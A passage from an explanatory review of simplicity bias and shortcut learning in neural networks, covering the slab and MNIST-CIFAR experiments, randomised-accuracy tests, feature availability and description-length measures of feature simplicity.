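| Colored MNIST | Digit; colour | 75%; 80% or 90% | Assumed | Reverse the link between colour and label |
| Waterbirds | Bird; background | Complete, apart from errors; 95% | Assumed | Compare accuracy across combinations |
| Texture-shape images | Texture; shape | Unknown | None | See which one the answer matches |
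| Digits on photographs | Digit; object | Not applicable, as training uses no labels | Assumed | Read each feature from the activations |

The ranking of features by simplicity is the weakest part of this approach. Writing a colour and a digit into an image does not make colour the simpler feature. Colored MNIST and Waterbirds were built to study unreliable correlations, not simplicity, so researchers who cite them as examples of simplicity bias have to add the ranking themselves. Morwani and colleagues say that arguing about simplicity is "intuitively easy" in such data, which is true of colour and digits, but an intuitive argument is not a measurement of simplicity.

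With fully synthetic data, researchers can prove that one feature is simpler than another. Shah and colleagues count exactly how many straight pieces a boundary needs on each coordinate of their synthetic data, and they apply the resulting ranking to MNIST-CIFAR by analogy. Hermann and Lampinen built inputs of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer can extract the feature in the first 16 digits but not the one in the other 16, because that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The harder feature always matched the label 90 per cent of the time, while the experimenters varied the easier one from 50 to 100 per cent, so they could make the easier feature the worse predictor, which Colored MNIST does not do.

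For images, they measured simplicity instead. They rendered ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from an untrained network's activations. Colour was the easiest to predict, followed by shape and then texture, in both types of network they tried. Because they measured simplicity before training the networks, the claim that networks learn simple features is not true by definition. But the measurement depends on the network, so another architecture could give a different order.

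Marty and colleagues combined several of these controls in 2026. Their version of Colored MNIST adds one of K random patterns as a watermark in the last column of pixels. The digit, colour and watermark each have their own noise setting. A larger K makes the watermark more complex because a network has to memorise more patterns to use it.

### Randomised accuracy

With the features listed, an experimenter can compute the randomised accuracy that Shah and colleagues use to measure a classifier f's reliance on them. Let S be the part of the input that the experimenter swaps, and R the rest. Draw a labelled example (x, y) and, independently, a second input x′ from the same distribution. Then

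S-randomised accuracy of f = P[ f(x′ on S, x on R) = y ]

Part S then carries no information about the label y.

Suppose every input has two blocks, A and B, that both equal the label, which is +1 or −1 equally often. A classifier that outputs the value of A is always right on ordinary inputs. If we randomise A, the new value agrees with the label half the time, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If we randomise B, accuracy stays at 100 per cent. The table adds two other classifiers, which answer +1 when their score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

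| Score | Ordinary accuracy | A randomised | B randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2A + B | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A + B − 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

These classifiers all have the same ordinary accuracy. Randomised accuracy separates the others from the last one, which predicts +1 only if both blocks are positive. But randomised accuracy is the same for A and 2A + B, even though 2A + B uses B. Randomising B lowers the score of 2A + B on a positive example from 3 to 1 half of the time, but doesn't change its sign. Shah and his co-authors therefore conclude that a network ignores B only if its scores, and not just its predictions, stay essentially the same when B is randomised.

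The problem grows with the number of features. If a score is the sum of eight blocks that all agree, it is 8 or −8, and swapping one block moves it no further than 6 or −6. No answer changes, so each block looks unnecessary. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found the same problem in a deep network trained on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, including a corner patch and a colour tint. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers detected no shortcuts. A test based on changes in the logits detected all eight.

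Randomised accuracy resembles a method that Leo Breiman introduced for tables of data in 2001, called permutation importance. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the formula. For feature j, shuffle the entries of column j and compare the average losses:

importance of j = average loss after shuffling − average loss before shuffling

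If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a feature's importance is ordinary accuracy minus randomised accuracy. For the classifier that outputs A, the importance of A is 0.5 and the importance of B is 0.

### When a swap is well defined

Shuffling one column of a table about people can produce rows that describe retired children, or people who finished school before they were born. Borgonovo and colleagues call such rows "impossible data". *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows the same problem for two strongly correlated features. Shuffling spreads points that lay along a diagonal across the whole square. Much of the measured importance then depends on how the model behaves far from its training data.

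Borgonovo and her co-authors propose restricted swaps, which keep the new points close to the original data. This suits their aim of measuring the information that only one feature carries, but it doesn't suit tests of simplicity bias. If every swan is white and every bear is brown, a swap that keeps this pattern replaces white with white. The network is never tested on an input whose colour and shape disagree, so neither feature would seem to matter, whichever one the network uses.

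Tests of simplicity bias therefore need unusual inputs, and the recipe ensures that these still make sense. The swapped input G(a′, b, ε) has a definite meaning if the program accepts every combination of a and b. For example, a red zero and a green zero are both clearly zeros. When both blocks of an image fully predict the label, half of the swaps pair blocks from different classes. Such pairs never occur in training, but each block is as legible as before. The network may still treat unfamiliar combinations differently. In Waterbirds, 5 per cent of the training images are mismatched, which reduces this risk.

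When two features overlap, an experimenter can't change one and leave the other fixed. For example, "which digit it is" and "whether the centre is empty" both describe a handwritten digit, but changing a zero into a one usually fills the centre too. To measure how much a network relies on each feature, the experimenter would need a program that sets the two separately.

Without a recipe, researchers have to edit finished pictures, and the edits can fail. Alavi compared exact background swaps, which are possible because the images consist of known parts, with edits by an image generator. The generator's edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of those that passed an automatic check changed the background from one type to the other. A network whose answer stayed the same after a failed edit might still have relied on the background.

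### Features the makers did not think of

This method can only compare the features that the dataset's makers choose. If they choose colour and digit, they can find out which of the two a network prefers, but not whether it uses stroke thickness, which came with the handwritten images. Swapping the whole digit also swaps the thickness, so any effect of thickness is counted as an effect of the digit.

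Alavi's experiments on images with eight shortcuts show that testing for only some of the shortcuts can mislead. In one experiment, Alavi varied four of the shortcuts at random during training, so that they no longer predicted the label, and left the other four in place. The network then classified images well when only the first four pointed to the wrong class. When only the other four did, its accuracy was 42 points lower than after ordinary training. Someone who knew of only the first four would have concluded that the training had worked. Alavi also derived a statistical guarantee for trained networks, but it does not cover shortcuts that none of the available edits change.

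Construction can also introduce errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds are landbirds. Asgari and colleagues had described the error in 2022. When a model correctly classifies a test image of one of these species as a landbird, its answer counts as wrong.

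Finally, controlling the features makes a dataset less realistic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, even though they contain natural photographs, and say that competing features are very hard to control in realistic datasets of that size. Unlike a digit stamped nine times on a photograph, the background of an ordinary photograph has no clear edges or fixed position, and it may share colours, lighting and outlines with the animal in front of it.

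## What did the slab and MNIST-CIFAR experiments find?

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and dozens of more complex ones. Any one of these features was enough to classify every example, but the networks used only the simple one. The study became a model for later work because it quantified simplicity and because other researchers reused its image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR.

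### Linear blocks and slabs

Each input in the synthetic datasets is a list of numbers, usually 50. Before the random rotation, each number is one feature, which the researchers call a block. There are three kinds:

- In a linear block, positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1.
- In a noisy linear block, a fraction p of the examples lie in the gap between these values instead, whatever their label.
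- In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate over k separate intervals, or slabs. With three slabs, for example, the negative examples are in the middle and the positive ones on both sides.

A block is simpler if it needs fewer linear pieces. A linear block needs one piece and a k-slab block needs k − 1, so a 5-slab block needs four and a 7-slab block needs six. A noisy linear block also needs one, but a classifier using only that block can be at most 1 − p/2 accurate, where p is the fraction of noisy examples, because the sign of the number matches the label in only half of them.

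From these blocks the researchers built five datasets. In the names, L stands for linear and MS for multiple slabs.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | One linear block | 5-slab blocks |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab block | 7-slab blocks |
| Noisy LMS-7 | One noisy linear block | 7-slab blocks |
| MS-5 | None, as all are equally simple | 5-slab blocks |
| LSN | One linear block | One 3-slab block, and noise |

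The main experiments used training sets of 40,000 to 50,000 examples. The researchers checked that networks of the same kind and size could learn the slabs perfectly from that many examples when the simplest feature was missing. So a lack of data or capacity doesn't explain why a network ignored the slabs when that feature was present.

### One feature out of 250

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7). They computed both randomised accuracy and randomised area under the curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives about 0.5.

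Randomising the simplest feature lowered the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51 for every type of network, while randomising all the other features at once left it at 1.00. Randomising the other features also left the logits of a fully connected network essentially unchanged, which rules out the possibility that the network used the slabs a little without changing any answers. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

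The result held under changes of activation function, optimiser, weight penalty and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), and with initial weights ten times larger or smaller than usual. The starting weights mattered only when they already contained a solution. At a reviewer's suggestion, Shah and colleagues also tried starting from a network that already used a complex feature. They blended the weights of a network trained on 7-slabs with random weights, then trained the blend on data that also had a linear block. If the trained network contributed half of the blend or less, the retrained network relied on the linear block alone. Even the unblended network came to rely partly on the linear block, although it had started with a nearly perfect solution.

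Reliance on one feature also makes a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. The margin of a classifier that averages over all d coordinates grows like √d, so an attacker has to change many coordinates to reverse its answer, whereas the margin of a classifier that uses one coordinate does not grow with d. The researchers computed universal perturbations, each a small change that causes errors when added to almost any input. On LMS-5, 99.6 per cent of the perturbation was in the linear coordinate. Networks with different architectures had essentially the same perturbation, as expected if they all used the same feature.

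### Why gradient descent neglects the slab

For LSN, Shah and colleagues proved that training produces this outcome. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d coordinates:

- x₁ = y
- x₂ is 0 if y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random if y = +1
- x₃, …, x_d are independent normal noise

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no bias terms. Training changes only the hidden weights, which start at small random values. Each output weight is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so an example stops affecting training once its score has the correct sign and is at least 1 in size. The number of examples must be at least of order d², where d is the number of input coordinates, and d must be at least of order √m·log m. This still allows many more hidden units than coordinates.

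After a bounded number of steps, the test error is close to zero with high probability. In every hidden unit, the weight on x₁, the linear coordinate, is then about 2/√m in size, while the weight on x₂ is at most of order 1/(√(dm)·log d). The weight on x₁ is therefore larger by a factor of at least order √d·log d.

According to the proof, this happens because each training step changes the weight on a coordinate in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate, over the examples for which the unit is active. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so every step moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab, y·x₂ is +1 and −1 equally often, so the changes cancel unless the unit is active more often on one side of the slab than on the other. That imbalance depends on the slab weight, which starts tiny. With step size η, the bound on the slab weight grows by a factor of 1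 + η/4 per step. Training takes about 4/η steps to bring the scores close to 1, so the bound grows by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. By then the loss is too small to cause much further learning.

The theorem has two limits. First, its conditions hold only when the input dimension d is enormous. The proof requires ln d ≥ (8c/η)², where c is above 14 and η must be below 4 to allow even one step, so d must exceed e⁸⁰⁰. The evidence for inputs with 50 coordinates therefore comes from the experiments. Second, its mechanism does not apply to MS-(5,7). Both 5-slabs and 7-slabs are symmetric around zero, and the researchers set the slab probabilities so that the two classes have equal variance. Neither block correlates with the label on average, yet the networks still relied on the block with fewer pieces. The number of pieces predicted this result, which the theorem does not explain.

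### A simple feature that predicts less well

In the experiments so far, every feature was a perfect predictor, so ignoring the slabs did not reduce the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data. But in noisy LMS-7 with p = 0.1, the linear block allows at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the forty-nine 7-slab blocks allows 100 per cent.

Fully connected networks of six sizes reached test accuracies of 94.0 to 94.9 per cent. When Shah and colleagues randomised the noisy linear block, accuracy fell to just under 50 per cent, so the networks were getting nothing usable from the slabs. Training accuracy was at least 98.4 per cent, which means the networks had memorised many of the noisy examples instead of using a slab that would have classified them correctly. For each size, the researchers searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and reported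 the best.

This is the strongest evidence in the study for a preference for simplicity. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the simpler feature was the worse predictor, and the networks still relied on it. The researchers did not conclude that SGD can never find the better solution, since even a wide search covers only some of the possible settings.

### From slabs to pictures

MNIST-CIFAR is the image version of this design. Each image in one class shows a handwritten zero above a photograph of an automobile, and each image in the other shows a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 by 32 pixels.

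Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. All four classified almost every test image correctly. Randomising the digits reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while randomising the photographs left it at 1.00. The pattern was the same when the researchers used the digits one and four, or airplanes and ships. The photographs alone were enough for GoogLeNet to learn to tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

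The researchers also tested two common remedies. The first was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. On MS-5, where all features are equally simple, different networks relied on different slabs. With too little training data, single networks reached about 75 per cent accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on that by roughly 15 and 20 per cent. On a version of noisy LMS-7 with p = 0.5, ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75 per cent, the limit for the linear block. Combining these networks did not improve accuracy because they had all learned the same feature and made the same mistakes. The researchers tested ensembles only on slab data, not on MNIST-CIFAR.

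The second remedy was adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attacker has altered by up to a fixed amount. The dataset had ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with wider gaps. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand changes of length up to about 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. Adversarial training made networks with 1,000 units per layer combine more of the simple 5-slabs, which let them withstand changes of up to 0.25, but they still ignored the complex 7-slabs. When trained against changes of 0.30 or more, which would have required the 7-slabs, the networks did no better than chance.

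On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98 per cent. The researchers report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table gives accuracies of about 50 per cent with the photographs randomised, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The same column also gives about 50 per cent for ordinary networks, which had passed this test perfectly elsewhere in the study. Most likely, the column is mislabelled and shows accuracy with the digits randomised.

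### Is a digit simpler than a photograph?

Nobody counted the linear pieces needed to separate zeros from ones, or automobiles from trucks, so the claim that the digit is simpler depends on the analogy with the slabs. In a published review of the paper by Shah and colleagues, a reviewer asked, "Is MNIST necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10?", and called the assumption intuitive but not otherwise justified. The reviewer also objected that the study offered no way to measure simplicity except in datasets where the researchers had built it in.

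The analogy is plausible. A few pixels in the middle help a lot in telling a zero from a one, while automobiles and trucks vary in colour, angle and background. However, networks can also predict the label more accurately from the digits. GoogLeNet misclassified almost 5 per cent of the photographs, while the digits allow nearly perfect accuracy. A preference for the digits could therefore reflect the fact that they are better predictors in practice, even if a perfect classifier could do equally well with either half. The noisy LMS-7 experiment rules out this explanation for slabs, but the study has no image dataset in which the digit is the worse predictor.

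This problem affects the explanation more than the observation. Whatever the reason, the networks ignored photographs they could have used, and a classifier that combined both halves would have withstood a change in the digits better. MNIST-CIFAR is good evidence that networks can ignore a useful part of an image, but it depends on the slab experiments to show that they do so because the other part is simpler.

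Another objection in the reviews was that one can always construct a dataset on which a given learning algorithm fails, so failure on constructed data is no surprise. This is true, but the results are still informative, because the researchers ranked the features by counting pieces before training, and the ranking correctly predicted which feature several quite different types of network would use. The experiments can't show how often ordinary data contain a simple feature that is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, on its own. Two reviewers thought the researchers had overstated their case on this point. One of them lowered the paper's score after the researchers replied, because the reply did not adequately address claims that simplicity bias "explains" adversarial examples and failures under distribution shift.

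A third reviewer suspected that the loss function, rather than SGD, was responsible, and cited earlier work in which modifying the usual cross-entropy loss led networks to learn more than the simplest solution. The theorem for LSN uses the hinge loss, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. But under both losses, examples that the network already classifies confidently change it little, if at all, and the experiments do not rule this out as part of the explanation.

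### Ten digits and ten kinds of photograph

Later researchers extended MNIST-CIFAR to all ten classes by pairing each digit with one kind of photograph. This version also let them test whether a network whose answers don't depend on the photographs still holds information about them in its hidden layers.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, began with theory. LSN is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide its classes, and most earlier proofs covered only data of that kind. They studied networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights, on general data. Early in training, the units hardly affect one another, and each one's growth depends on a function of its direction v:

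G(v) = (1/2n)·[y₁φ(v·x₁) + … + yₙφ(v·xₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, and φ is a slightly smoothed ReLU. G measures how well a single unit's output agrees with the labels. Units that settle on directions where G is largest in absolute value grow fastest, and the others stay too small to matter. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's width, so a network with thousands of units behaves like one with a few.

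Tsoy and Konstantinov showed that the bias becomes extreme as training continues on one family of datasets that no flat boundary can separate. In these datasets, the positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis, and the negative examples cluster around two opposite points on another. In the limit, the network keeps only the four directions that point at the clusters. The proof assumes that a network with four units converges in a particular way, and they supported this assumption with partial proofs and simulations.

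The theory suggested that long training might erase information about complex features. To test this, researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on the ten-class images and saved its last hidden layer at different times. They then paired digits and photographs at random and fitted a linear classifier to the saved activations to predict the kind of photograph. Its accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the same network trained on the photographs alone and 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for the digits was about 99 per cent. Between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points. Without a penalty on large weights, the linear classifier lost no accuracy but needed much larger weights, so the information about the photographs had become fainter but had not disappeared. The network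 also favoured the digits in a further test where they did not match the label perfectly during training, so their perfect predictive power is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), including two of the original researchers, also studied the ten-class data in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They proposed that a network does learn complex features but makes many more copies of the simple ones. In a small network trained on coloured digits, 26 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer closely tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape, although colour was the weaker predictor.

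Such copies matter because they change how much influence each feature has in the last layer. Suppose two features predict the label equally well, but the hidden layer contains nine copies of the first and one of the second. The linear classifier with the largest margin gives all ten units the same weight, so the first feature has nine times as much influence as the second. To counteract this, Addepalli and colleagues added a penalty, the feature reconstruction regulariser, which is high when a second function, usually a simple one, cannot reconstruct the hidden activations from the logits. If the logits carried information only about the digit, this function could not reconstruct the activations that describe the photograph.

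The MNIST-CIFAR experiment used a separate ResNet-18 for each half of the image and joined the outputs in a final linear layer. It measured reliance on the photographs by replacing the activations for the digit with their average over all digits.

| Training | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained with digits shuffled | 65.1% |
| Regulariser on the last layer only | 59.1% |
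| Regulariser on the last layer, then on the rest | 68.1% |
| Digits shuffled from the start | 88.5% |

The second row supports the idea that the last layer leaves some available information unused. But even after retraining, accuracy was more than 20 points below that of a network trained without informative digits, so the hidden layers had also learned less about the photographs than they could have.

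The first row is surprising because 51.9 per cent is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, whereas the networks in the original study made no use of the photographs. Part of the difference may come from the test. An average digit doesn't strongly favour any class, so even a weak response to the photograph can decide the answer. A randomly drawn digit strongly favours one class, usually the wrong one, and can outweigh the same weak response. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues also found that the logits hardly changed when they randomised the photographs. The experiments also differ in the number of classes and in whether each half has a separate network, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Extreme simplicity bias is therefore well supported for the two-class images, but the ten-class networks still made some use of the photographs, despite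 relying much more on the digits.

### Networks that use the photographs

In a doctoral thesis, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the two-class images and found a way to make networks attend to the photographs. The method trains a small four-layer network repeatedly on the same data and blocks what earlier rounds relied on most. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts in order of strength:

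W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input to which the matrix responds, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network normally.
2. In every layer except the last, take the three strongest input directions and add them to a list V.
3. Start again from fresh weights, and remove from the weights and from every update any component along the directions in V.
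4. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

To see which half of the image a network used, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class and kept the label, then did the same with the photograph. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced errors on nearly all images, and swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 70 per cent of images, while the error after swapping the digits fell below 50 per cent. The strongest directions in the first layer changed accordingly, resembling whole digits at first and then finer and finer curves. The photographs played little part until most of the signal in the digits had gone.

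Shah and colleagues had already shown that networks can learn the photographs when trained on them alone. The new result is that a network can come to rely on the photographs while every image still contains an informative digit, even though the training procedure doesn't specify which half is which. This contradicts the strong reading of the original study, that any network trained on these images, by any method, will ignore the photographs.

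It does not overturn the finding about ordinary training, because the first round was ordinary training and reproduced the original result with a different network. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives more weight to weaker directions, did not make the network use the photographs either. A version of the method that treated each weight matrix as one long list of numbers also failed to do so, probably because two such lists can easily be at right angles without representing different features.

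The late networks also did not use both halves of the image at once, as the robust classifier that motivates this research would. They depended on the photographs instead of the digits, and their errors on ordinary test images increased because the photographs are harder to classify. The hidden layers changed less than the answers did. A linear classifier trained on the middle layers of five early networks told automobiles from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy, and one trained on those of five late networks reached 69.3 per cent, with a spread of 3.9 points between runs.

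The blocking method brought little benefit on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and tested how well a linear classifier could classify a different set of images from their activations. Ensembles made with the blocking method reached 30.4 per cent, and ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8 per cent. Measured by their hidden layers, the blocked networks resembled one another about as much as the ordinary ones did. Yunis's explanation is that a network can store the same information in new directions, so blocking a direction may not block the feature.

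## What makes one feature simpler than another?

Ranking features by simplicity requires a measure of simplicity. Counting linear pieces gives a ranking for slabs, but nobody knows how to apply that count to colours and textures. The many other measures include how rapidly a function oscillates, how many linear regions a ReLU network divides its inputs into, and how much the output varies. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) calls them inequivalent. Paren expects the measures to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions, but did not test this. With constructed data, researchers can rank the features, then check the ranking directly by training a network and seeing which feature it relies on.

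### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen ranked features by how well a linear classifier could read them from an untrained network, even though its weights are random. Colour was simplest, then shape, then texture. The classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and from ResNet-50.

They tested whether this ranking predicts the effect of training by training both types of network on images in which either of two features was enough to determine the label. When the features were shape and colour, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training, although it predicted every label. When the features were shape and texture, shape was easier to read than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order,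 which matched the ranking made before training.

A feature can be readable without affecting the output, so Hermann and Lampinen used their binary inputs to measure reliance directly. They tested a five-layer network on data in which only one of the two features predicted the label. When the easy feature had matched the label in 80 per cent of training examples and the hard one in 90 per cent, the network relied more on the easy one. It relied on the hard one when the easy feature had predicted the label poorly in training. Simplicity therefore trades off against predictive power, so ranking features by simplicity alone can't determine which one a network will use. The training set had only 256 examples, and the balance might differ with more data.

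### Availability and predictive power

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies the trade-off between a feature's predictive power and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. It uses datasets in which the researchers could set the two separately.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Within a class, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c, and in the main experiments their correlation is 0.6. The best guess at the label from one number alone is its sign, so the mean determines the feature's predictive power:

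P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictive power of 90 per cent, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85 per cent.

The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. Raising it makes the feature a larger part of the input, much as a bigger object fills more of a photograph, without changing its predictive power. The researchers can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing its part of the input through random layers of tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped activation function). To recover the feature, a network has to undo these layers.

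Even an ideal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, because the shortcut carries information about the label. If the core feature has a predictive power of 90 per cent and the shortcut 85 per cent, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the ideal classifier, recording the predictions of both on a 30-by-30 grid of values of z_s and z_c. A classifier's reliance score is 1 if its predictions follow the sign of the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone, and 0 if they follow both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's.

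The core feature's predictive power was always 90 per cent. When the shortcut predicted the label equally well, eight-layer ReLU networks trained on 3,200 examples favoured the shortcut if it was amplified more than the core feature. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it predicted the label less well.

Depth and nonlinearity increased the bias. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and was 85 per cent predictive. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than a network of the same size with linear units. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks favoured the less deeply nested feature when both were equally amplified.

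The results for amplification show that counting linear pieces is an incomplete measure of simplicity, because it ignores a feature's scale. Classifying by z and classifying by 64z each take one threshold at zero, so they count as equally simple. Amplification may also explain why a network trained on toy images of stars and moons learned to classify by location, although the number of white pixels was an equally linear rule. With weights of equal size, the location rule separates the classes by the sum of the two objects' brightness, but the white-pixel rule separates them only by the difference.

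Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures. A circle represented the shortcut and a square represented the core feature, and each feature's value set the colour of its shape. The circle covered 400 pixels at first, and the researchers enlarged it to up to five times that size. As it grew, ResNet-18 relied on it more, even though both features were equally predictive. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even when the circle predicted the label less well than the square did.

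They also derived the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel to calculate how much the learned function changes when one feature's amplification changes. Both features have the same effect in a linear network, but in a ReLU network the feature with the larger α·μ has the greater effect. By this rule, a shortcut that is 85 per cent predictive has a greater effect than a core feature that is 90 per cent predictive once it is more than about 1.24 times as amplified (1.28/1.04). A shortcut that is 60 per cent predictive would need to be about five times as amplified.

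The derivation replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the data vary little within each class. The difference between the two features also appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias for small changes but little information about its size. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

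Nobody can set a feature's availability in photographs with a single number. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99 per cent predictive and the background's predictive power varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. They found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities labelled "attractive" or not, where smiling was the other feature. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. However, they inferred availability from the network's reliance on the background, which is what availability is meant to explain. The training set also had only 1,200 images, so the network may have been unable to recognise birds with close to 99 per cent accuracy, which would make the background the better predictor in practice.

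Their next experiment avoided this problem because they chose the changes in availability beforehand. They made the birds larger, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. These changes made networks rely more on the bird, as predicted. The same happened when they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

### Simplicity as description length

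Amplification and nesting are settings of one data generator, but Marty and colleagues propose a measure that can compare features as different as a colour and a handwritten digit. They treat learning as data compression, which lets them measure a feature's simplicity and predictive power in bits.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a model and then use its predictions to encode the labels briefly. If the model gives the correct label a probability q, that label costs −log₂ q bits. A label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one predicted with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. Some of this cost comes from noise in the labels and is the same for every model. For N examples, the rest of the description length is

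bits to state the model + N × excess bits per example

The simpler feature has the smaller first term, and the more predictive feature has the smaller second term. Suppose a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while a model that uses shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the total is 300 bits for colour and 1,050 for shape. At 6,000 examples, both totals are 1,300. Beyond that, shape has the smaller total, because its better predictions save more bits than its longer model adds. If networks behave like the best compressor, they should switch from colour to shape at about 6,000 examples.

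The difficulty is finding how many bits it takes to state a neural network. Listing all the weights would give an enormous number even for a network that had learned something trivial. Prequential coding avoids this by never sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, and then proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions.
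2. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next label using the retrained network's predictions.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The receiver can now train the final network without any more bits, so the message encodes both the labels and the model. To find the model's share, Marty and colleagues take the message's total length and subtract the number of bits the labels would have needed if the sender had used the final network from the start.

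For example, suppose the first 10 labels take 1 bit each, the next 90 take 0.5 and the next 900 take 0.1, for a total of 145 bits. If the final network needs 0.05 bits per label, it would encode all 1,000 labels in 50 bits, and the other 95 bits are attributed to the model. If the network learned a feature more slowly, the labels would need more bits for longer, and the remainder would be larger. In practice, researchers retrain the network only at certain points and encode a whole block of labels with each version. With this method, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their uncompressed length.

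To measure the cost of a single feature, Marty and colleagues shuffle all the others, so that a network can learn only from that one. They then calculate the training set size at which networks should switch from relying on one feature to relying on another. Finally, they train new networks on the original, unshuffled data and find the size at which the networks actually switch.

Their version of Coloured MNIST allows two kinds of switch. In one experiment, the digit determined the label and the colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

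In another experiment, the digit predicts the label 85 per cent of the time, and colour alone is useless because red stands for large digits in half of the images and small digits in the other half. The watermark shows which of these two colour codes applies. A network that memorises 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each code, can combine watermark and colour to predict every label. Networks relied on the digit when given a moderate number of examples and, as predicted, switched to the watermark when given many.

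Marty and colleagues repeated these comparisons with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. This is good evidence that costs measured one feature at a time can predict which feature a network will use when both are present. The experiments used small fully connected networks because every point on a cost curve requires training a network from scratch.

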